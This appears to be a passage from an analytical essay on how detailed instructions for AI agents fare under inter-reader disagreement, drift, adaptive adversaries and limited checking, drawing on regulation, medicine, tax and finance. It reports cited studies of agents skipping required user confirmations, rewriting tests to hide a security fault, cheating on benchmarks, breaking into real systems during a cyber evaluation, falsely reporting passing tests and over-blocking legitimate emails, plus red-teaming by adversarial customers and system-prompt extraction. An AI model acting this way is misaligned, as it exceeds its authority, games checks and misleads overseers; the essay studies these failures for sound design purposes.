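In Braithwaite and Braithwaite's study of nursing-home inspections, more detailed rules seem to have produced less agreement. Australia introduced 31 broad standards in 1987, including one for a "homelike environment". By 1986, American inspectors had more than 500 federal rules, and most had to check more than a thousand rules including state ones. The researchers had expected the Australian standards to be unreliable.

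In Australia, an experienced nurse inspected each home at the same time as an official team, and neither knew the other's ratings. The American figures come from earlier studies.

| Inspectors compared | Homes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Australia: official team and independent nurse | 50 | Same rating for "homelike environment" in 88% of homes; reliability of total scores 0.93 |
| Wisconsin: state and federal teams | 20 | Both teams found 8% of 437 deficiencies |
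| New York and Massachusetts: state and independent teams | 13 | Both teams found 58% of deficiencies |
| Tennessee: two state teams | 21 | The second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first had cited |

Differences in measurement exaggerate the contrast. The Australian percentage counts homes where both sides found nothing wrong, but the American ones count only deficiencies. Suppose two teams check 500 rules, each cites 20 violations, and eight of those are the same. They share 25% of the violations that either team cited, but their raw agreement across all 500 rules is about 95%, and their kappa is 0.38. Timing also affects the comparison, because the federal inspectors in Wisconsin arrived about a month after the state team, while the teams behind the 58% figure visited together.

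But the Australian result was probably not due to chance. For 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half the homes received a "met" rating, and the inspectors agreed about problems as often as they agreed that a home had met a standard.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite attribute the difference partly to how inspectors coped with so many rules. American teams forgot some rules and used others out of habit. They often decided that something was wrong and then searched for a rule to cite, so having more rules gave them more discretion, and two teams could record the same problem differently. Australian teams could discuss the evidence for every standard, and had to explain their ratings to the home's managers.

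Clear rules could also produce unpredictable decisions when following them made no sense. One Chicago inspector found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms that shared a toilet. The rules prohibited this arrangement, but neither resident could use the toilet, and moving them would have caused distress. The inspector ignored the violation but warned the managers that a colleague might cite them for it.

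Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledge that the studies were small and flawed, and that their conclusion could be wrong. The countries also differed in more than the number of rules. For example, 93% of Australian nursing directors had attended a course on the standards, which could have increased agreement about what the standards meant. Greater agreement also did not always mean better protection. American inspectors often found medication error rates of 10% or more, while Australian inspectors consistently missed such problems in their first inspections.

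An AI model can check hundreds of rules separately without getting tired, so forgetting should be less of a problem for it than for an inspector. Overlapping rules are still a problem, though. The models that used Cisco's long definitions could choose between provisions that supported different answers, like the inspectors who searched for a rule to cite.

### When detail narrows disagreement

Added detail is most likely to increase agreement when it replaces a disputed phrase with something every reader can identify the same way. "Within 30 days of the delivery date in the order record" leaves much less to argue about than "within a reasonable time". A ruling on a common dispute can also increase agreement. For example, the shop could specify that a kettle used once to test it still counts as being in its original condition.

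Readers can agree on what a rule requires even when the answer isn't a number or a date. Australian inspectors might never have agreed on what counts as good food, but they could agree on whether residents liked what they were served. The standard worked because inspectors knew whose opinion mattered. A gift policy could similarly have the agent find out whether the recipient wants to keep the item, instead of judging whether it was suitable.

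Detail can create more disagreement when it defines one vague term with several others. If the shop defines "original condition" as "clean, undamaged and suitable for resale", readers have three questions to settle instead of one. If two readers agree on each question 90% of the time, independently, they agree on all three only about 73% of the time. They may still reach the same decision when they disagree on a question, for instance if both think the item is dirty. Overlapping provisions also cause disagreement unless the text gives one of them priority.

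An operator can test a proposed change by giving the old and new text to models from different companies, along with the same sample of difficult requests. Comparing kappa for the two versions shows whether the new text improves agreement beyond chance. The models' reasons can also suggest what to fix. If the models cite the same clause but interpret a word differently, the word needs a clearer definition. If they cite different clauses, the policy may need an order of priority. Someone who knows what the rule was intended to mean should also review the answers on which the models agree, because they may all have made the same mistake.

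## Whether the environment stays as the instructions describe it

A refund policy that every reader interprets the same way may still lead an agent to do the wrong thing a year later because of *drift*, which is any change in the environment, the norms or the model after the instructions were written.

### Four kinds of drift

| What changes | Example in a refund policy | Effect on the accounting |
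|---|---|---|
| The mix of cases | The shop starts selling food, but its rules assume that customers can send everything back | Coverage falls, and rules more often apply to cases they don't fit |
| The right action | One kettle model turns out to overheat, so reselling returned ones becomes dangerous | Rule correctness falls |
| The governing norms | A new law gives customers 60 days instead of 30 | Rule correctness falls, usually on a known date |
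| The model | The operator switches to a version that treats "should" as optional | Compliance or default judgment changes |

The four kinds of change differ in how easily an operator can notice them. Governments publish new laws, usually before they take effect. A change in the mix of cases appears in the record of requests, for example as a rise in the share of case types that occurred only once. An operator who knows when the model changed can retest it for the regressions described earlier. A change in the right action is often the hardest to notice, because neither the requests nor the agent's handling of them looks any different.

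### Why detailed text ages faster

If each provision has a 98% chance of staying right for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all n provisions are still right after t years is 0.98^(n·t).

| Provisions | At least one wrong after one year | At least one wrong after three years | Average number wrong after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 18% | 45% | 0.6 |
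| 100 | 87% | 99.8% | 5.9 |

An operator with 100 provisions can therefore expect to find a wrong one almost every year. But on average, about 6% of provisions are wrong after three years whether the text has ten or 100, so each provision in the longer text is just as likely to be right. The longer text is at a disadvantage when several provisions apply to the same case. The claim for the faulty kettle involved four provisions, and the chance that all four are still right is 92% after one year and 78% after three.

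Detail also makes a provision more likely to become outdated. "Refund customers the way they paid" depends on very little, whereas "Refund card payments through the blue portal within five days, using form 12" depends on the portal, deadline, form and bank's procedures all staying the same. If a provision depends on five independent facts, and each has a 98% chance of staying true in any given year, the provision has about a 90% chance of lasting one year and a 60% chance of lasting five.

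In practice, changes are rarely independent. A new payment system might make 15 provisions wrong on the same day, while the rest stay accurate for years. An operator can reduce this problem by referring the agent to a maintained record, such as the current list of payment methods, instead of copying its contents into the policy.

### How fast revision has to be

Added text helps only where revision outpaces drift, and the earlier accounting of harm shows by how much. Say that right provisions go wrong at a rate of δ and the operator repairs wrong ones at a rate of ρ. The share of provisions that are right then settles at ρ/(δ + ρ). Following the text causes less harm than default judgment only if

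ρ/δ > (h_w − h_d)/(h_d − h_r)

In the refund example, the rate of harm is 15% with a wrong rule, 5% with default judgment and 1% with a right rule. Compared with default judgment, a wrong rule adds 10 percentage points of harm and a right rule removes 4, so the operator has to repair rules at least 2.5 times as fast as they go wrong to keep the rules from increasing harm overall. If rules stay right for ten months on average, the operator has to repair a wrong one within four months on average.

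With a better model, the operator has less time. If default judgment causes harm only 2% of the time, the ratio rises to 13, and the same operator has about three weeks. This calculation assumes that every provision starts out correct, applies equally often and is repaired correctly. It also takes the repair rate as given, although that rate depends on how soon the operator learns of errors (discussed later under feedback).

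### How long medical guidance lasts

Medicine has some of the best measurements of how quickly detailed guidance goes out of date. A systematic review gathers the trials of a treatment and usually combines their results. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), Shojania and colleagues followed 100 reviews and looked for new evidence important enough to justify an update, such as a newly reported harm or a change of at least half in the size of an effect. The median review went 5.5 years before such evidence appeared, but it appeared within two years for 23% of the reviews and already existed for 7% when they were published. Reviews of heart treatments went out of date much faster than the rest.

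Clinical guidelines, which tell doctors what to do, last about as long. *Median life span of a cohort* (Alderson, Alderson and Tan, 2014) studied guidelines from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and found that about 86% were still current after three years, with a median lifetime of about 60 months. *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations* examined individual recommendations in four Spanish guidelines and found that 25 of the 113 sampled potentially needed an update after roughly four to five years. If the rate was steady, about 5% became doubtful each year, more than twice the rate in the table above.

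Revision is often slower than this. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* reports that 43% of the 682 systematic reviews Cochrane published in 2010 had been updated with a new search by June 2017. Yet the conclusion changed in only 8 of the 204 updates that combined results for a main outcome, partly because 111 of them added no new trials to that calculation. Much of the work therefore confirmed text that was still right. In fields that produce a lot of research, *Systematic online living evidence summaries* puts the median life of a review at just under three years. It also describes a review of nerve pain in animals that, when updated after the same interval, had 11,000 new publications to screen.

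A *medical reversal* happens when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than an earlier or less intensive one. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered 3,017 trials. Of the 1,644 that tested established practices, 396, or about 24%, ended in a reversal. A later count in cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%. Neither figure is the share of all medical practice that is wrong, since researchers may prefer to test practices they already doubt.

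One reversal concerned thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots developed in 10% of those with stockings and 10.5% of those without. Adverse events occurred in 5% of those with stockings and 1% of those without. The stockings had probably never worked for these patients, and only the evidence had changed. An agent with the guideline in its instructions would have recommended the stockings consistently, and a more detailed guideline would not have made it safer.

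### A tax code that changes every year

The US tax code changes faster than most medical guidance. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the US tax agency, counted about 4,680 changes between 2001 and 2012, or more than one a day.

Even a simple number in the tax code can become wrong partway through a year. At the start of 2025, the standard deduction for a single person was $15,000. A law signed on 4 July raised it to $15,750 for the whole year. An agent with the older figure in its instructions would have started giving wrong answers that day, even about income earned in January.

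Detailed instructions still work in this domain because the changes are public, official and dated. The agency also publishes inflation-adjusted amounts every year, so a company can replace a whole table at once. The instructions need exact amounts because nobody could file a tax return using "deduct a reasonable amount", even though that wording would never go out of date. Detailed instructions can therefore work even when a domain changes often, if someone reliably publishes the corrections and the operator installs them promptly.

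### Portfolios and estimation error

In finance, a detailed rule can be wrong from the start because its author had too little data. *Estimation error* is the gap between a value calculated from a limited sample and the true value. To choose the mix of investments with the best balance of risk and return, an investor must estimate each asset's average return, how much that return varies, and how each pair of returns moves together. With 25 assets, that means 25 averages, 25 variances and 300 covariances. An investor who puts an equal amount in each asset needs none of these estimates.

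Average returns are especially hard to estimate. If a stock's monthly return has a standard deviation of 5%, an average estimated from ten years of data has a standard error of 5%/√120, or about 0.46 percentage points a month. That is about 5.5 points a year, so an investor can't reliably tell a stock that will return 7% a year from one that will return 9%. The optimising formula uses the estimates as if they were exact, so it puts more money into whichever stock happened to do well.

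*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 optimising methods with equal weighting on seven datasets. None consistently beat equal weighting on later returns. Using values typical of the US stock market, the paper calculated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weighting with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

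That calculation assumes that the market behaves the same way throughout, but 3,000 months is 250 years. Drift makes estimation error harder to reduce, because a longer record includes conditions that no longer hold, and using only recent data leaves the estimates noisy. A shop that sets a refund limit for each product from past fraud faces the same choice about how far back to look.

*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) disputed this result, arguing that equal weighting looked superior because researchers had estimated expected returns from short, rolling samples. With longer samples, or even simple but plausible assumptions, optimised portfolios usually did better. The paper does not solve the problem of estimation error, but it suggests that a detailed method can succeed when its inputs don't come only from recent data.

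### Haldane on bank capital

Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England applied this reasoning to regulation in *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), a speech he wrote with Vasileios Madouros. A dog can catch a frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant, without solving equations about wind and gravity. Haldane argued that bank regulators had tried to do the equivalent of solving the equations. The first international agreement on bank capital, Basel I, was 30 pages long, while Basel II was 347 and Basel III was 616.

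Much of the added detail concerned *risk weights*, which require a bank to hold more capital against riskier assets. Large banks could calculate many of these weights with their own models, which involved many estimates from fairly short histories. The *leverage ratio* compares capital with total assets, regardless of risk. Haldane found that, among about 100 large banks, the leverage ratio before the financial crisis was a better predictor of which banks would fail than the risk-weighted ratio.

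Critics reasonably answer part of this by pointing out that if every asset needs the same capital, a bank can raise its expected profit by replacing safe assets with risky ones. Basel I had this fault because it put nearly all loans to companies in one category, and Basel II added detail partly to correct it. Haldane's evidence also comes mainly from a single crisis, in which many losses came from assets that the weights had treated as safe. The leverage ratio might predict less well once regulators enforce it, because banks would then have a reason to work around it.

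The Basel Committee, which writes the agreements, kept risk weights at the centre of its rules and added a minimum leverage ratio of 3% as a backstop. This simple limit can still constrain a bank whose detailed calculations are wrong. A refund policy could similarly combine a detailed schedule for each product with a fixed daily limit on the agent's total refunds.

### Instruction files and the code they describe

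The files that developers write for coding agents should be especially likely to go out of date, since the code changes daily. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, compared 3,602 such files with the projects they describe. They checked 41,090 claims about where a file or folder is and 184 rules about which parts of the code may use which others.

Ghimire and Damian estimate that about 2.2% of the claims about locations were real errors, similar to the 3.5% in documentation for human readers. About 1% of the correct claims went out of date each month. Developers or their agents fixed 61% of these, usually in the same change that moved the code. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended.

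The rules were much less accurate, but age wasn't the main reason. Reviewers confirmed that the code already broke 33 of the 184 rules on the day they were written. The software check found only four rules that held at first and failed later. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file. One rule told agents not to use a library because the team was removing it, but the project still imported it in 132 places.

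Such a rule describes the code the team wants, but an agent also sees many examples of the opposite in the existing code, and it may be unclear which to copy. Ghimire and Damian suggest that the file state the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. Checking a rule against the code when someone writes it may also catch more errors than watching for drift later. However, the study followed most files for only about two months, so it shows little about how they age over longer periods.

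Revising instructions can bring them and the code closer together. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,540 changes to rules for AI coding tools. In a sample of 160 changes, the affected code and other files followed the rule 49% of the time before the change and 72% afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from developers editing the code along with the rule. More than half of the 1,540 changes expanded or enriched the existing text, leaving developers more to maintain.

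### Notes that outlast their occasion

Some agents write their own instructions by saving notes about a user's preferences. They read these notes in later sessions, where the task may be quite different. The notes stay the same even though the mix of cases has changed.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note. In a new session, the researchers gave it that note and a simulated task with much higher stakes, such as a large payment, in which it should have checked with the user first.

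When it had no notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the required check in fewer than 1% of attempts. With notes, it did so in 79% of everyday tasks and 81% of coding tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 58% and 49%. The notes also made the agents skip safety checks that they could have run without disturbing anyone.

In 69% to 94% of their notes, depending on the model, the agents turned a remark about one chore into a standing rule, such as never asking for confirmation before deletions. If minor chores make up 10% of later tasks and every other task needs a check, a rule that covers all tasks is right only 10% of the time, while one limited to minor chores is right whenever it applies.

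Recording the original context helps, but not reliably. When agents received a transcript of the earlier session instead of a note, the two models acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of attempts, depending on the model and the set of tasks. In tasks with many items to process, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time, whether it received a note or a transcript. Liang and colleagues found that how broad a note seemed did not consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely, so an operator can't find the dangerous notes just by reading them.

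Similar failures occurred when the original instruction was a sound repair procedure. Agents updated outdated software tests to match correct code and wrote notes on what they had done. Later they faced the reverse case, where the test was right and the code had a security fault. In 77% to 80% of attempts, three of the models changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault, compared with at most 15% of attempts without notes.

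The effect varied between models. On a benchmark of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Claude Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%. Liang and colleagues tested mostly one family of models, and they designed their high-stakes tasks to reveal this kind of failure, so the rates may be lower in ordinary use.

### A false description of the environment

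An instruction can also be wrong about the environment from the start. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment.

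Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations. The models had mostly assumed that whatever they could reach was part of the exercise. The false statement also affected how the models treated evidence against it. Claude Mythos 5 recognised early that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.

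Of the other two models, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and continued anyway. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, but it had already broken in. Anthropic cautions that these were separate incidents and not a controlled comparison.

Besides containing an error, the instructions set no limits on where the models could search. Anthropic thinks the models would probably not have gone online if the prompt had clearly listed the systems in scope. It also thinks they might have behaved differently around real systems if the prompt had told them they had internet access. Anthropic does not report testing either change. It also mentions measures outside the prompt, including checking every route to the internet before a test and monitoring the logs in real time. A program can check whether a machine is online before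 each run, and the operator can cancel the run if the result contradicts the prompt.

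## Whether someone gains by getting round the instructions

While drift can make instructions wrong even if nobody has read them, an *adaptive adversary* changes their behaviour in response to the instructions in order to defeat them. For example, if a shop refunds clothes without inspecting them, some customers may notice and start buying coats to wear for a weekend and then return.

A domain has adversaries mainly when someone would gain by getting round the instructions. A patient gains little by getting round a rule about antibiotic doses, but someone who wants opioids to sell could gain a lot by getting round a rule about opioid prescriptions. The agent itself can also be an adversary, if it games the test that measures its work (discussed later under checking outcomes).

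### How an adversary changes the accounting

The earlier accounting took the mix of cases as given. Suppose that an ordinary request is of type i with probability p_i, and that the agent causes harm in a share h_i of requests of that type. If a share a of all requests comes from adversaries who have found the type that the agent handles worst, the overall rate of harm is

H = (1 − a)·(p_1·h_1 + p_2·h_2 + …) + a·(largest h_i)

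Suppose a refund agent causes harm 1% of the time on most types of request, but its policy has two weak spots. Each affects one in 1,000 ordinary requests. The agent causes harm in 60% of the requests that reach one weak spot and 40% of those that reach the other. The next table compares three ways to improve the policy.

| Change to the policy | Harm with ordinary customers only | Harm when 5% of requests come from adversaries |
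|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Halve harm everywhere except the weak spots | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Repair the worse weak spot | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Repair both weak spots | 1.0% | 1.0% |

An operator who tested only ordinary requests would choose to halve the common harms and would see almost no benefit from repairing the weak spots. The repairs prevent far more harm when there are adversaries. Repairing only the worse weak spot has a limited effect because the adversaries move to the other one.

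Real adversaries don't always find the worst weakness, and they look for profit rather than failures. A request that works 10% of the time and pays $2,000 earns an average of $200 per attempt, while one that works 60% of the time and pays $50 earns $30.

### Persuasion and avoidance

An adversary can defeat a rule in two main ways. *Persuasion* means getting the agent to set the rule aside or misapply it, as when a customer pleads for an exception on day 31 of a 30-day return window. This lowers the compliance rate. *Avoidance* means arranging the facts so that the letter of the rule gives the adversary what they want, as when a customer wears a coat for three weeks and returns it on day 29. This lowers rule correctness, because the agent follows the text and still causes harm.

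More detailed instructions can make an AI system harder to persuade but make its rules easier to get round. Almost any story could be a reason to pay if the policy is "handle refunds reasonably", whereas most stories are irrelevant if it is "no refunds after 30 days". But customers learn from the 30-day rule exactly how long they can use a coat and still return it, while under the vaguer policy they can't be sure that day 29 is soon enough. Anthropic gives resistance to manipulation as one reason for having some firm rules, as a later section on kinds of detail explains.

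Some adversaries lie about the facts. Detailed instructions help against this if they tell the agent to rely on a record, such as the delivery date in the order system, instead of what the customer says.

### How well agents resist persuasion

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour et al., 2025) turned 20 airline tasks and 30 retail tasks from τ-bench into a security test called τ-break, in which the simulated customer always wants the agent to do something the policy forbids. In the main comparison, GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer. The agent broke the airline policy in 42.5% of attempts when the customer had no particular strategy, and in 70% when the customer planned around the policy. Across all 25 pairings of five models, the average rose less, from 46.7% to 61.1%.

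In the shop, strategic customers succeeded against GPT-4o in only 2.5% of attempts. The researchers had added one simple rule, that the agent must authenticate customers before acting, and a tool for doing so. The low rate fits the idea that clear rules make an agent harder to persuade, but the tool may account for part of the difference. Other models broke the same rule in up to 31.7% of attempts.

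The researchers also tried stating that the policy outranked the customer's requests, and repeating the policy before each reply. Repeating only the relevant parts worked best. But strategic customers given four attempts still succeeded at least once in more than 80% of tasks.

The models in that study date from 2024. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in another simulated shop. Each adversarial customer wanted something that an explicit rule forbade. The customers did not see the policy, but they adapted to the agent's replies. The next table shows how often the agents failed.

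| Model | Customer without a set strategy | Customer with an adaptive strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.8% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.3% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.2% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.0% | 42.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.8% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 22.9% | 48.4% |

In many tasks, the customer eventually asked for something the policy allowed, so some of these failures were wrongful refusals rather than breaches. In a harder version of the test, the average failure rate rose from 39% to 56%. Sending the full policy again just before the attack did not lower the combined failure rate of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was 50.4% without the reminder and 51.3% with it.

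Explicit rules alone therefore don't stop persuasion. Neither study compared a clear rule with a vague one on the same requests, so it is still uncertain how much clarity helps.

Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested five models in ten kinds of customer service and found that the success of profit-seeking customers varied greatly from one kind of service to another. Airline support was the easiest to exploit.

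In *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026), four banking agents each handled between 49% and 65% of 107 simulated fraud attempts safely. The hardest cases involved money mules, who move stolen money through bank accounts for other people. No agent handled more than two of these nine cases safely. A mule who uses their own account can pass an identity check honestly, so a rule about identity offers little protection.

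A large body of rules can also make the right one harder to find. Gemini 3.6 Flash handled 64.5% of the attempts safely when its search tool returned the relevant documents, but 51.0% when it had to find them among 698. These results are preliminary and come from a company that sells AI infrastructure. Pai and Xian ran each task once and used a language model as the only judge. They also included no honest customers, so the results don't show how many legitimate requests the agents would have refused.

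### When attackers satisfy the named signal

Avoidance is harder to notice than persuasion because the agent appears to be following its instructions. Litvak (2026) studied avoidance in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* using PhishNChips, a benchmark in which an agent reads an email and decides whether to follow its link or block it. Phishing emails try to trick people into opening harmful links, often to steal passwords. Litvak tested 11 models with ten system prompts on 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones, for a total of 220,000 evaluations.

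*Recall* is the share of phishing emails that the agent blocks, and the *bypass rate* is the share it lets through. The *false positive rate* is the share of legitimate emails that it blocks.

GPT-4o-mini's bypass rate ranged from under 1% to 97% depending on the prompt. These prompts were all short and differed mainly in their priorities, so the range is stronger evidence about the effect of wording than about the effect of detail. A prompt that put security first had an average bypass rate of 7% across the 11 models, but it also made them block 57% of legitimate emails.

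More specific instructions seemed to solve this problem. In most of the phishing emails, the link led to a different domain (the main part of a web or email address, such as "example.com") from the one in the sender's address. In one prompt, Litvak called this mismatch the most reliable sign of phishing and told the agent to base its decision primarily on it. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini's recall was 93.7%, compared with an average of 32.8% for the six general prompts, and its false positive rate was 3.8%, compared with an average of 15.1%.

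But an attacker can easily make the two domains match. Litvak separately analysed the 73 phishing emails in which they matched. The next table shows average recall across the 11 models.

| Prompt | Other phishing emails | Emails with matching domains |
|---|---|---|
| General description of the task | 54.9% | 81.2% |
| Security first | 93.1% | 96.6% |
| Named signal | 84.6% | 43.1% |
| Named signal, plus a warning not to trust the content | 92.4% | 46.5% |
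| Named signal, plus an instruction to block if unsure | 98.6% | 87.9% |

The agents failed because they followed the instructions. Litvak used a keyword search to analyse 281 longer replies in which an agent let one of the 73 emails through. In 98% of these replies, the agent treated the matching domains as a sign that the email was legitimate. In about 10%, it noticed something suspicious but dismissed it because the main check had passed. Qwen 3 still caught 94.5% of the 73 emails, apparently because it kept considering other evidence.

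These results are a clearer example of displaced judgment than the coding experiments described earlier. With only a general description of the task, the models caught about twice as many of the matching emails as they did with the named signal. A general shift towards blocking less could explain part of this loss, because the named signal also led the models to block fewer legitimate emails, but it can't explain all of it, because they also caught more of the other phishing emails.

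Litvak also reports that narrow instructions lowered the recall of models that were already good at detecting phishing. Claude Haiku 4.5's recall fell the most, from 94.6% to 75.4%. But with the general prompts, Haiku had also blocked about 81% of legitimate emails. Litvak's figures imply that the narrow prompt reduced this to under 3%, which made Haiku far more usable even though it caught fewer attacks.

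Whether the named signal helps overall depends on how many attackers adapt. If a is the share of phishing emails in which the domains match, average recall is 84.6% − 41.5a with the named signal and 54.9% + 26.3a with the general description. The named signal therefore gives higher recall when a is below about 44%. In the benchmark, a was 7.3%, so the overall score reflected little of the weakness.

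The study has several limits. Litvak worked alone, and a language model wrote the emails, although the phishing links were real. The sender and link domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate emails, which made the signal look more accurate than it would be in ordinary mail. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of 100 other legitimate emails in which the domains did not match. Litvak also did not test the slower, more capable reasoning models, which might rely less on a single signal.

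### A standard behind the rules

Tax authorities have long dealt with avoidance. A *tax shelter* is an arrangement that reduces tax, and an abusive one follows the letter of the rules while defeating their purpose. Legislators can write a new rule against each shelter, but taxpayers then look for gaps in the new rule. Lawsky (2024), in *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations*, argues that translating tax law into a formal, computer-readable form could let people with less expertise develop and defend shelters.

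Many countries have therefore added a *general anti-avoidance rule*, which is really a standard that backs up the specific rules. The UK's version, the general anti-abuse rule (GAAR), dates from 2013. According to LexisNexis' *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) meaning*, it applies to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. In an opinion of 29 July, the GAAR Advisory Panel (2026) concluded that neither entering into nor carrying out one scheme for disguising pay was reasonable.

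Levmore, in *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law*, discusses an article by David Weisbach that emphasises that such rules work only one way. The tax authority can use one to deny a benefit that the letter of the law allows, but a taxpayer can't use one to claim a benefit that the letter denies. The article also suggests a link between standards and simplicity. If a general standard deals with abuse, the specific rules don't have to anticipate every scheme.

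A shop could use the same design by keeping its 30-day limit and having the agent refer a request to a manager if the customer seems to have bought the item only to use and return it. This would make the limit harder to get round without giving customers much new opportunity to persuade the agent. A customer who talked the agent out of referring the request would get only what the 30-day limit already allowed.

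One of Litvak's prompts had a similar structure. It kept the named signal but warned that matching domains don't guarantee safety, and it allowed the agent to block an email that looked suspicious for other reasons. Ten of the 11 models caught more of the 73 matching emails than with the named signal alone. GPT-4o-mini's recall on them rose from 30.1% to 76.7%, while its false positive rate rose only from 3.8% to 8.2%. But with the same prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 67.6% of legitimate emails and Claude Sonnet 4.5 blocked 51.9%. The permission to block for other reasons seems to have led both models to treat far too many emails as suspicious.

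A standard also can't give the agent facts it lacks. Litvak retested three models on ten of the matching emails that had already got past all three with this prompt, and each model again let through at least seven. The agents couldn't look up a domain's age, so they judged the domain partly by whether its name sounded established. Because of how Litvak selected the emails, these results show why the prompt failed but can't be used to estimate how often it would fail.

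Anti-avoidance standards have drawbacks in law too. *Gladwellian Taxation* (Loutinsky, 2021) notes that they depend on how judges interpret them and often have to be rewritten. *Textualism Without Tax Shelters* (Nielsen, 2021) explains that some judges in the United States have limited similar doctrines so that taxpayers can rely on the law as written. A customer who followed the refund policy exactly and still didn't get a refund could likewise complain that they couldn't rely on the policy as written.

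### Medical billing and bank capital

In medicine, *upcoding* means billing for a patient under a code that pays more than their condition justifies. Medicare, the US health programme mainly for older people, pays hospitals a fixed amount for most admissions, depending on the diagnosis and treatment. In *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (2005), Leemore Dafny studied a 1988 reform that changed the prices for 43% of Medicare admissions. Hospitals responded mainly by moving patients into the codes whose prices had risen most, and for-profit hospitals did so more than others. A more detailed list of codes can match payments to costs more closely, but each price difference between similar codes gives hospitals a reason to choose the one that pays more.

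In finance, *regulatory arbitrage* means restructuring a business or transaction so that a lighter rule applies, with little change in the underlying risk. Under Basel I, a bank needed no capital for an unused promise to lend if the promise lasted a year or less. Banks responded with promises that lasted 364 days. Basel II later required some capital for most of these promises.

With the 364-day loan promise, the coat returned on day 29 and the phishing email with matching domains, someone could easily satisfy the rule while defeating its purpose. A rule is harder to get round when satisfying it removes the gain. If the shop pays nothing until the warehouse confirms that it has received the right kettle, a customer who wants a refund has to send the kettle back, which is what the shop wanted. Detail like this can reduce harm even when adversaries are common, but detail that relies on an easily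 faked signal probably works only until adversaries learn about it.

### Keeping the instructions secret

Hiding the text of a weak rule from customers can make an attack harder, but it doesn't prevent one. When Nakash and colleagues removed the step in which the adversary analysed the airline policy, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 70% to 55%, still above the 42.5% for customers without a strategy. The adaptive customers in the tests by Hashemi Rad and colleagues never saw the policy, yet they caused every model to fail in more than a quarter of tasks.

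Prompts are also hard to hide. *Just Ask* (2026), a study of extracting system prompts from deployed models, concludes that current technology can't keep them secret. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) reports that longer and more structured prompts are harder to recover, so added detail may offer a little protection. But an adversary may need only one provision, and can sometimes work it out from the agent's decisions. If a shop inspects returns only above a secret value between $1 and $1,000, an adversary can find that value to the nearest dollar with ten yes-or-no answers.

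Secrecy can also harm honest customers. Someone who doesn't know about the 30-day limit may miss it, and can't tell whether the agent applied the policy correctly. The US tax agency publishes the rules on what people owe but not the formula that helps it choose which returns to audit. A shop could similarly publish its refund conditions and hide only the signs of abuse that lead to a manual check. It would still have to replace those signs as adversaries discovered them.

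## Whether outcomes can be checked

A shop can't replace a sign of abuse that customers have learned to fake until it notices that the sign no longer works, and for that it needs a way to tell wrong refunds from right ones. A *checkable outcome* is a result that someone can reliably verify as right or wrong without spending too much time or money. When outcomes are checkable, an operator can find and fix bad rules, and can sometimes have a program enforce the good ones.

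### Who checks, at what cost, how accurately and when

A checker needs access to the facts, and the agent shouldn't be the only one to check its own work. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave coding agents small software tasks with and without a 278-word file of rules. One agent, Codex CLI, passed 99.0% of Dhuri's hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it. One rule was to protect against duplicate requests, and another was to do exactly what the task asked. Where the two clashed, Codex CLI followed the first. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. Its own tests had passed, but more than half of the hidden tests failed. The hidden tests reflected Dhuri's reading of how to resolve the clash, but an operator who relied on the agent's report wouldn't have known the rules clashed.

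The effort each check takes determines how many cases someone can check. A program can compare every refund with the order records with almost no effort, while a manager may need ten minutes to judge whether a conversation was fair. If 1% of 1,000 daily refunds break a rule, a reliable program finds about ten breaches a day. At the same rate, a manager who reviews 50 conversations a day finds about one unfair conversation every two days.

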